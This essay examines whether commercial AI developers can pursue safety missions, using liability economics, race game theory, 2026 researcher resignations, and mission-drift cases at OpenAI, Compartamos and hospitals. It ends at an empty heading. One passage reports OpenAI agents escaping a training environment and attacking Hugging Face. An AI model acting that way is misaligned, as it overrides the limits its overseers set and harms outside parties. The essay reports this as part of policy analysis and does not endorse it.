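Suppose a new model earns its developer $10 billion in profit and is worth $20 billion more to customers than they paid. The model also has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, is $100 billion.

The developer owns assets worth $2 trillion. Even if the law holds it fully responsible, a court can't collect more than that, so it expects to pay only 0.1% of $2 trillion, or $2 billion.

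| Billions of dollars | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | +10 | +10 |
| Customers' benefit beyond the price | +20 | 0 |
| Expected harm, or expected payment for it | −100 | −2 |
| Total | −70 | +8 |

Society loses $70 billion on average and the developer gains $8 billion, so a developer that follows its financial interest will release the model. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, after the title of Steven Shavell's 1986 article. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to be careful or to avoid dangerous activities.

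Society breaks even on this model when the chance of disaster is 0.03%, because the expected harm then equals the $30 billion of benefits. The developer breaks even at 0.5%, almost 17 times higher. The developer also has less to gain from safeguards than society does. Tests that halved the original 0.1% risk would be worth $50 billion to society but would save the developer only $1 billion in expected payments. If the tests cost $3 billion, a developer that cared only about money would skip them.

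Owners who care about other people could still stop the release. By Hart and Zingales's reasoning, a stockholder would vote against it if she gave other people's losses more than about a tenth of the weight she gave her own profit. Many people care about strangers that much. But she would have to believe the 0.1% estimate, and the managers who produced it may want to release the model.

These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the chance of disaster were 0.01%, the expected harm would be $10 billion and society would gain $20 billion from the same product. The developer's revenue and profit would be the same in both cases.

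### Making developers insure and pay

Some people conclude that the law should ignore AI companies' missions. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, sets out a proposal for governments to treat AI developers as ordinary profit-seeking firms, make them pay for the harm they cause and require them to insure against it. If the public wanted more innovation than this allowed, it could subsidize it openly. The alternative is to treat developers as public-interest bodies and spare them expensive liability, on the grounds that society gets much of the benefit of their work.

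The proposal has several strengths. The same rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and nobody would have to decide whether a chief executive was sincere. A company could no longer, in Nottingham's phrase, "plead mission to dodge liability". The proposal would also expose a hidden subsidy. When a developer doesn't pay for the risks it creates, the public bears them without compensation, and no legislature has voted on the size of that subsidy.

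A company that really made AI safer shouldn't need such a plea. A fair premium for $2 trillion of insurance would be $2 billion for a developer with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and $200 million for one with a 0.01% chance. If insurers could tell the two apart, the safer one would have lower costs than its rival.

One objection is that heavy insurance costs would stop companies from doing good things, such as giving students free access. The law student thought free access was just good business. A reader who commented on the essay agreed, saying they got Photoshop free at university and were still paying for it 20 years later. A better version of the objection is that full liability could block worthwhile products. A developer that had to pay for all of the expected harm would release the imagined model only if the chance of disaster was below 0.01%, because it earns just $10 billion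 from it, but society would benefit at anything up to 0.03%. Between those figures, the developer would not release the model unless it could charge more or the government made up the difference. An open subsidy would deal with this better than a general exemption from liability, which would also cover products far more dangerous than society should accept.

Nottingham also doubts that AI companies behave like profit-seekers, because fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead the most important research and many of them care about things other than money. This may well be true, but the proposal doesn't depend on greed, because even a board that cares about its mission has to pay the premium.

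Insurance is the harder problem. The imagined model would need $100 trillion of cover, at a fair premium of $100 billion. No single insurer could pay such a claim, as Anthropic has warned its investors. A smaller policy would leave the public to bear the largest losses, and insurers would struggle to price a risk with no past cases.

Liability should work much better for ordinary harms, such as fraud, leaked data or bad medical advice. A company with $2 trillion in assets can pay for a $50 billion accident, so it has good reason to prevent one. For disasters larger than the developer's assets, the government would have to act beforehand, perhaps by charging a fee for the risk, requiring particular safeguards or forbidding the release. All of these require somebody outside the company to estimate the danger, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. There is still a strong case that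 a mission shouldn't excuse a company from paying, but it doesn't follow that payment is enough.

### What good accounts are evidence of

Anthropic's sales are strong evidence that its customers find Claude useful. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Customers who were already buying a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold, which businesses rarely do with a product that doesn't work. Some may be buying only because their competitors have, in which case part of each customer's gain is another's loss, but this is true of many useful products.

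The accounts also help show whether the company can last. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan, enough to cover about two years of operating costs at the third-quarter rate. But it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing over the next two decades, so its survival depends on sales continuing to grow. The company has to survive to keep doing safety research, but survival would also let it keep making the world more dangerous, if that is its effect.

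A high market value is weak evidence that investors consider a company safe, because stock prices are a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe. Stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a 0.1% chance of losing everything should lower the price by only about 0.1%, whether the disaster would cost the public $2 trillion or $100 trillion. Ordinary daily price movements would hide a change that small. Investors also have no financial reason to worry about human extinction in particular, because no other investment would pay out either.

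A loss is no better evidence than a profit that a company acts in the public interest. A company may lose money because it spends heavily on safety or because it has bought too many computers. The largest cost behind Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was computing power rented at short notice.

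## The argument that a safety mission needs a profitable company

Computing power is also the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic give for being businesses at all. People who worry about AI can work at a university or a charity, but the founders of both companies concluded that nobody would donate enough to build the most capable models. Their case for selling AI in order to make it safe runs roughly like this:

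1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whoever abstains.
2. A careful developer at the frontier improves the outcome through its research, its example and its influence on the law.
3. Staying at the frontier takes capital that only a successful business can attract.
4. The company will use its position for safety even when that is costly.
5. So the company's commercial success serves its mission.

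Anyone who accepts all four premises and cares only about humanity's survival should be glad when Anthropic wins a customer. But the argument can fail even if every premise is partly true. For example, a developer might help a little but speed up its rivals a lot.

### From donations to billions a year

Soon after Musk first sued the company, OpenAI (2024) published extracts from its founders' emails. In 2015, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion instead, to "avoid sounding hopeless". He promised to cover whatever others did not provide, but gave less than $45 million. In early 2017 the founders tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed, and favoured attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. In December 2018, after he had left OpenAI,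 he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself against a lawsuit, so they are a partial record. They are still convincing evidence of the cost, because Elon Musk, who was suing over the move away from charity, had been the bluntest about how much money OpenAI would need. But the founders were asking how to keep up with Google, which donations clearly could not pay for. Whether a safety mission required keeping up with Google is a separate question.

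Anthropic tried to answer that question in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. Its staff expected many of the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems close to human ability, and some of their safety techniques worked only on large models. So researchers who wanted to study those problems had to work somewhere that could afford such models. The essay also acknowledged the danger of speeding up AI progress. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

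Anthropic's position has changed a lot since then, according to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) by Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there until about August 2026. Zarkesh recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, and then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Later, by Zarkesh's account, its people came to think it desirable to push towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

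Mowshowitz finds the same aim in the 2026 S-1. He says the core business plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The plan is plausible. According to Anthropic figures in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*, in early 2024 Claude could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later it could handle tasks that take 12 hours.

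In June 2026 Anthropic also warned that AI could soon build itself and urged a global pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. But it thought that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less, according to a summary by Fudan University. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the S-1. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic needed money in 2023 to study dangerous models, and by 2026 it was telling investors that its business depended on the process it wanted the world to pause.

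### Whether someone else would build it anyway

In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do it with more enthusiasm. Philosophers call this the problem of *replaceability*. If George takes the job, slightly fewer weapons get made, but many people feel that this does not settle whether he should take it.

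Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought consequences mattered, so he could not dismiss it, but he believed people used it too freely. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would now notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. Similarly, if six AI companies each bring powerful AI forward by two months, each can say its own effect is small, but together they leave everyone else a year less to prepare.

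Later writers have disputed how replaceable people are. William MacAskill argued in 2014 that someone could do good by taking a lucrative job in a harmful industry and giving the money away, partly because another person would otherwise do the job. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded, wrote a year later that it had overemphasized replaceability. When a skilled person turns down a job, the employer may have to pay more, wait longer or accept someone worse, so slightly less work gets done. The same reasoning applies to companies. If Nottingham is right that fewer than 100 people can lead the most important AI research, a new developer that hires ten of them is not easy to replace.

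"Someone will build it" could mean that someone will build it eventually, which is very likely, or that someone will build it just as soon, which is much harder to believe. The case for founding a careful company needs something close to the second claim, because safety researchers and legislators are short of time.

Suppose five well-meaning groups each consider founding a frontier company, and that a new company would make things worse. If each group independently has a 20% chance of misjudging this and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. When any one of several parties can act alone, the one that acts tends to be the one that most overestimates the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse*. They recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgement, for example by taking a vote, even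 if they themselves conclude that they should go ahead.

The history of the industry fits this pattern fairly well. DeepMind's founders were talking about the dangers of AI around 2010. Google bought the company, and OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Every founder could say that others would build the technology anyway, and each new company strengthened that argument for the next founder.

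Still, the curse is a weaker objection to Anthropic than to OpenAI. A founder who acts first can start a race, but the race had already begun when Anthropic was founded in 2021. The calculation also assumes that founding the new company is a mistake. If the company would help, a rule of deferring to sceptics could prevent the one useful company from existing.

### What a careful company does to its rivals

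Zarkesh credits Anthropic with achieving much of what its founders hoped to do. It set precedents for safety and transparency, published useful alignment research, worked with politicians on regulation and did much to make people aware of the risks. But Zarkesh finds the company's overall effect on the world hard to justify. Anthropic itself pushed the frontier forward, Chinese developers advanced faster through *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another), and competition from Anthropic pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

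Zarkesh worries even more about cooperation. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of anyone else who might lead, which gives its staff a reason to keep distrusting them. Staff who came to trust OpenAI more would find Anthropic's own acceleration harder to justify. Distrust also weakens Anthropic's example. As EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises the letter, a company's safety standards may have little effect on rivals that do not trust it. Zarkesh does not estimate how much Anthropic sped up or delayed anyone's schedule, so the letter is better evidence of how people inside the company reasoned than of how much faster the race became.

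Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the logic of the race itself. They write mainly about countries, but the reasoning carries over to companies. People who favour racing think that whoever gets AGI first could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who this is, and that others are racing or soon will. The two philosophers sum up the view with these payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

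| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs. Racing means giving up some safety for speed, and the winner also suffers if it loses control of its system. The winner may also be unable to dominate anyone. Racing alone might therefore be worth only 2, with each company getting 1 if both race. A should still race if B is certain to, but if A expects B to hold back, A does better by holding back too. Each company needs some assurance that the other will hold back, and a new competitor that sprints for the lead weakens that assurance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude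 that seeking cooperation is better than racing, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race.

They also list several kinds of catastrophe, and a careful winner could prevent only some of them. It might avoid building a system that seizes power or misusing the one it builds. It could do much less about two dangers that grow as the race speeds up, whoever is ahead: a country going to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, and a series of rapid disruptions that together overwhelm a society.

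Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, does not accept the prisoner's dilemma either, but for a different reason. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, writes that Karnofsky strongly rejects the idea that everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If other developers would go at full speed regardless, Anthropic adds less to the race than its critics think, but its restraint would also achieve less. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of several frontier companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. This makes the other developers look less indifferent, although calling for a slowdown is easy and none of them had stopped.

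### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of leading when the most dangerous systems arrive, and that if it leads, it will reduce the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points compared with whoever would have led instead. Its expected benefit is 30% of 3, or 0.9 percentage points, so founding the company makes the world safer only if it adds less than 0.9 points of risk by speeding up the race.

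It is easier to think about this in months. Suppose that one more year for research and lawmaking would reduce the risk by 1 point. The company then breaks even if it brings powerful AI forward by about 11 months. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Breaks even if it speeds up AI by |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 points | 11 months |
| Only a 50% chance that it uses its lead for safety | 0.45 points | 5 months |
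| Only a 10% chance of leading | 0.3 points | 4 months |
| Rivals copy its research, which cuts the risk by 0.3 points even if it does not lead | 1.1 points | 13 months |
| A year of preparation is worth 3 points | 0.9 points | 4 months |

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation shows why it matters so much how careful the other companies are. The 3 points measure the difference between this company and the likely alternative, so if OpenAI or Google would be nearly as careful, most of the benefit disappears. The company also speeds up the race whether or not it leads, so it does that harm every time but delivers the main benefit only three times in ten.

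Better sales increase both the expected benefit and the harm from bringing powerful AI forward. If strong revenue raises the company's chance of leading from 30% to 40%, the expected benefit grows by 0.3 points. The extra revenue then serves the mission only if it brings powerful AI forward by less than about four more months. A company's growth alone is therefore not evidence that it is making anyone safer, even if one thinks the company was worth founding.

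Closing Anthropic now would not reverse whatever acceleration it caused up to 2026. Someone could therefore consistently think that founding the company in 2021 was a mistake and that closing it now would be another.

### Safety work outside the frontier companies

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is trying to build safe AI without customers or stockholders. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is a lot for a research charity, but Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much in a single quarter on computing power it rented at short notice.

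In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) says he has a plan to secure billions more. This partly confirms what OpenAI's founders worked out in 2017, since he too thinks he needs that kind of money. But he hopes to get it without selling a product. If he succeeds, he will show that a frontier project doesn't have to be a business, though he has not yet raised the money.

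Much useful safety work costs far less, because people can test a powerful model without owning one. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he doubts that the public will demand restraint while it can't see what happens at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. Even an honest employee of that company is badly placed to check it independently.

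Safety work outside AI companies has its own limits. Evaluators need access that companies can refuse, and a university's discovery doesn't make any model safer until a developer uses it. Karnofsky believes some kinds of impact are possible only at frontier companies, and Bengio concedes that their staff have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. One well-funded company willing to try out safety methods on its best models could therefore be very useful to everyone else. This is a good argument for having such a company near the frontier, but a much weaker one for having it lead or grow as fast as it can.

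### Giving up the lead

Wiblin asked Karnofsky, in effect, when a careful company should stop. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if he had an AI that could do unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it wanted to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. It might frighten governments into regulating and persuade other companies to stop too, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. A reader quotes his answer below the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

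This reasoning is sensible for any single decision, but it creates a problem for the argument as a whole. People who believe that humanity is safer with their company in front will see every loss of ground as a danger to both humanity and the business. Their mission then gives them a reason to avoid the sacrifices that were supposed to justify it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, later reasoned along these lines. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, he said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

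Defenders reasonably answer that a company can use a lead to slow down, for instance by taking three extra months over tests when its nearest rival is six months behind. Zarkesh counts Anthropic's recent delay to its next large training run among the company's meaningful sacrifices. Carlsmith goes further and thinks there may come a time when the company should drop out of the race, publish its alignment research and campaign for restraint. But the company would have to recognise when to act, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone can fix that moment in advance with a test result. A lead that looks safe may also look smaller a few months later.

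### The 2026 resignations and the people who stayed

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic "in search of a more cautious approach", according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and left the industry, writing in a thread on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views within five days.

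Coxon attacked the argument from influence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. He argued that trying to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better way, and he thought there probably was one. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

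Researchers had left AI companies with warnings like this before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that this time important people still at Anthropic endorsed the warning in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed and then, according to paddo, published a plan to keep building.

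So Coxon and the colleagues who answered him largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether a careful person does more good inside an AI company. Carlsmith had joined Anthropic the year before to help design Claude's character, although he thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He wants binding limits on everyone, but until they exist, he sees no contradiction in trying to improve what one company builds.

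David Robinson made a more practical complaint about OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work as carefully as nuclear power stations do. In early October he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's culture was broken. The company releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson thought this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing with the models' abilities. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. If Robinson is right, a company can employ people who care about safety and still be less careful than the argument requires.

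Five days later Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He rejected the claim that America must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each company's belief that it must beat the others because only it would behave well. He wrote that no company and neither country was ready to build self-improving systems safely, and that safety teams inside the companies were not slowing the race enough.

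Bengio's advice to leave is more persuasive for pretraining researchers like Coxon than for alignment researchers like Hubinger. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company's models probably improve a little more slowly, but without an alignment researcher the company may build the same models with less idea of what is wrong with them. Bengio could answer that safety research also speeds up development when it makes the next model easier to ship. That is true of work that makes a model more reliable for customers, but much less true of work that finds reasons not to release it.

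Benton says his former colleagues feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and perhaps take part in enormous harm. He thinks companies could escape this choice by restraining themselves together, but that would currently expose them to antitrust suits.

People who stay at an AI company and people who leave both have personal motives for their beliefs. Those who stay keep their salaries, friends and shares, and those who leave may want to feel that leaving was necessary. Bengio admits that he played down the dangers for years so he could continue research he loved. Zarkesh began to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

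## How commercial pressure changes a mission

Motivated reasoning can also change a whole company, through decisions that each seemed reasonable to the people who made them. The result can be *mission drift*, a gradual move away from an organisation's stated purpose towards what brings in money. Because this can happen without anyone intending it, critics can easily allege it but will find it hard to prove.

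### Telling drift from honest adaptation

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to change. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. In 1958, after a vaccine had largely defeated the disease, it turned to birth defects and told donors about the change. A company that discovers its safety tests don't work should likewise replace them, even if it once promised to use them.

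Three questions help to separate this kind of adaptation from drift:

- Did the company announce the change and give its reasons?
- Would the founders' stated aims support it?
- Do the company's changes always point towards revenue?

A company with a good communications department can always give plausible reasons for changing its policies. Comparing the changes with the founders' aims is also a weak check if those aims were vague, since "benefit humanity" supports almost anything. The direction of the changes is harder to fake. Suppose a company revises its policies six times, and each honest revision is equally likely to raise or lower its revenue. If the revisions were independent, the chance that all six would raise revenue is 1 in 64. Real revisions aren't fully independent, because a single discovery, such as computing power costing far more than expected, can push several decisions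 the same way. But a company should have to explain why its new evidence always happens to support the more profitable policy.

### How the pressure builds

A company that raises money on a forecast of growth hires people and rents computers to match, and then has to meet the forecast to raise more. Investors may also write conditions into the contract. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit business, according to Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit governance. Keeping the old structure would have been very expensive by October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and removed the caps on investors' profits.

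Employees who own shares have a similar interest. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an average of about $44 million each, according to estimates made when it went public. A delay that took 10% off the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million. Even those who plan to give their money away might hesitate to support a delay, because their charities would receive less.

Competition makes a promise more expensive to keep. A company adopts a standard when doing so costs little, a rival then sells a similar product without it, and managers conclude that the standard does no good unless everyone follows it. Kaplan's remark about competitors follows this logic, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument may be correct, but a company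 can use it against almost any costly promise.

The people most likely to object also tend to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation in decline often loses the members who care most about quality, who are also its best critics. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees would object to weakening a safety rule. After each dispute, a quarter of the objectors resign, and only one in ten of their replacements would object. After three disputes, only about 19 employees would object, even though nobody has changed their mind.

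When a mission is vaguely worded, commercial pressure can change how a company pursues it without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI can serve "all of humanity" by giving a chatbot to a billion people or by holding back a dangerous model, but only the chatbot builds a market.

### Why measured work crowds out the rest

A company can measure its revenue every day, but not how much it has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows what happens when an employer needs several kinds of work but can measure only some of them.

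Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She divides her time between building new features and searching for rare dangers, but her employer can count only the features. The company needs both kinds of work, so suppose its benefit is the hours spent on features multiplied by the hours spent on dangers. Because her salary is fixed, she doesn't mind how she divides her time and does what the company asks. If it asks for 20 hours on each, its benefit is 20 × 20 = 400.

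The company then adds a bonus *b* for every hour's worth of features, but nothing for an equally tiring hour on dangers. If she cares only about money, any bonus above zero leads her to spend all her time on features. She may even work 50 hours, but the benefit falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

When an employer offers a bigger reward for the work it can measure, employees put less effort into the work it can't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, might stop teaching anything the test leaves out. The best contract may therefore have no bonus, even if the employer can measure some of the work perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom present this as an explanation for "paying fixed wages even when good, objective output measures are available".

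Many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake. An engineer who does will keep looking for dangers as long as she values an hour of that work more than the bonus she could earn by building features instead. If the bonus grows, she may stop, even though she cares about safety as much as before. For most employees, shares are a weaker incentive than such a bonus, because one engineer's features hardly affect the share price of a company worth $2 trillion. Shares matter more to executives and to any large group deciding whether to delay a model.

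In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can also divide up jobs, giving the measurable tasks to some people, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to different people on steadier pay. This is a reason for an AI company to keep a separate safety team, and perhaps to pay it in something other than shares.

### Microlenders and hospitals

Microlenders make small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away. One of them, Compartamos, began in Mexico in 1990 as a charity, became a for-profit lender in 2000 and sold shares to the public in April 2007. Its existing owners sold 30% of the company and received about $450 million, none of which went into new loans. Borrowers were paying roughly 100% a year on their loans, including tax.

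Muhammad Yunus, who won the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit, accused Compartamos of becoming the kind of moneylender that microcredit was meant to replace. Richard Rosenberg, of the microfinance research group CGAP, examined the accounts in 2007. He accepted that tiny loans are expensive to make, but found that Compartamos charged far more interest than it needed to cover its costs and grow. Its return on equity (yearly profit as a share of the owners' investment) had averaged more than 50%.

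Compartamos's founders replied that large profits would attract investors and competitors to the industry, which would then reach far more poor people than charity could. Compartamos had grown from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006. The founders' aim of reaching the poor supported this growth much more clearly than it supported the interest rates.

Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman later tested how the loans affected borrowers by having Compartamos expand into a random selection of 238 areas in northern Mexico. They reported in 2015 that access to the loans had, on average, neither transformed people's lives nor done widespread harm. Drifting towards profit therefore doesn't necessarily mean doing damage, but borrowers would gain more from the same loan at 60% interest than at 110%.

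Mersland and Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) looked for drift across the microfinance industry, using 11 years of data on nearly 400 lenders in more than 70 countries. Its main measure was average loan size, because a lender that abandons the poor for richer customers will make bigger loans. It also checked whether lenders were moving into cities, lending less to women or replacing group loans with individual ones. Average loan size had not risen across the industry. Lenders that made more profit per customer tended to make larger loans, but lenders with lower costs made smaller ones, so efficiency could partly offset the effect of profit.

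This is good evidence against the idea that commercial lenders inevitably stop lending to the poor. But the study didn't measure the price of loans, so it would have missed the dispute over Compartamos, which kept making small loans to poor women but was criticized for how much it charged them.

Hospitals allow a cleaner comparison because many have changed their legal form. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. The study found no difference between the two groups in how death rates changed or in the share of poor patients treated.

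An earlier study, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), was less reassuring. It found that in the first year or two after a hospital became for-profit, deaths rose, profits jumped and staff numbers fell. The researchers had predicted that quality would suffer most where patients could not easily see it, much as the multitask model implies. The two studies cover different periods, and conditions may have improved in between. Researchers could settle the question by counting deaths, which regulators and insurers also do. Nobody has an equivalent count for an AI company's effect on existential risk, so the later hospital study is only limited reassurance about AI companies.

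### OpenAI's mission statement, 2016–2025

OpenAI had to describe its mission each year in a public tax form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reproduces the wording from nine filings:

| Tax years | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" and to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the sentence about sharing openly |
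| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy" AI itself instead of helping the world to build it |
| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely" to the main sentence |
| 2024 | Cuts everything except the aim to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Ebrahim noticed the last change in a form released in November 2025 and concluded that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. When OpenAI restructured, it said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

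The missing "safely" is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained the word, but in the texts she reproduces, only the 2022 and 2023 filings do. The earlier ones refer to "safe" AI. OpenAI's public charter had also contained nearly the same short mission statement since 2018. Still, Ebrahim makes a good practical point that it is harder to hold directors to a commitment to safety that their mission doesn't mention.

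OpenAI also dropped a more important phrase from the same form, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which it had used to describe itself since 2015. The founders' aims plainly don't support removing this. But the phrase had been doubtful since 2019, when OpenAI first took investors' money, so removing it mostly made the statement match what the company had already become.

### OpenAI's safety teams, 2024–2026

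In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research.

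*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by campaigners who have pressed California's attorney general to supervise the company more closely, lists three more closed teams: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI closed Preparedness shortly before its agents escaped from a training environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The campaigners say in one passage that all four closures followed the October 2025 restructuring, but OpenAI had closed two of the four teams in 2024. The timing of the last closure also doesn't show that the Preparedness team would have prevented the attack.

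OpenAI's explanation for closing Superalignment is reasonable in principle, since engineers may ignore a separate safety team. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests a drawback. When safety researchers work in teams that have products to ship, their managers can see late products much more easily than undiscovered dangers. Moving the researchers would fit the founders' aims only if the work continued, and OpenAI apparently didn't keep a promise of computing power, which is a bad sign. All four closures also suggest that safety is losing priority. OpenAI has taken some steps to strengthen safety, such as appointing the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its charity's board in September 2026, though its agreement with California required it to add a director of that kind.

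### Advertising after "a last resort"

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that he saw it as "a last resort". On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites this as an example of companies keeping voluntary principles only until they become inconvenient.

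OpenAI said that advertisements would pay for free and cheap access, so that more people could use ChatGPT with fewer limits. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see people's conversations, and it kept advertisements out of its more expensive subscriptions. This argument is stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge, because the founders wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and many users can't afford a subscription.

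Altman never ruled out advertising, but he called it a last resort, and OpenAI didn't show that the alternatives had failed. The change clearly moves OpenAI towards revenue. It also gives the company a new reason to want people to spend more time with ChatGPT, whatever it promises about the answers. So OpenAI passes the test on reasons, has a fair argument on its founders' aims and fails on direction.

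### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026

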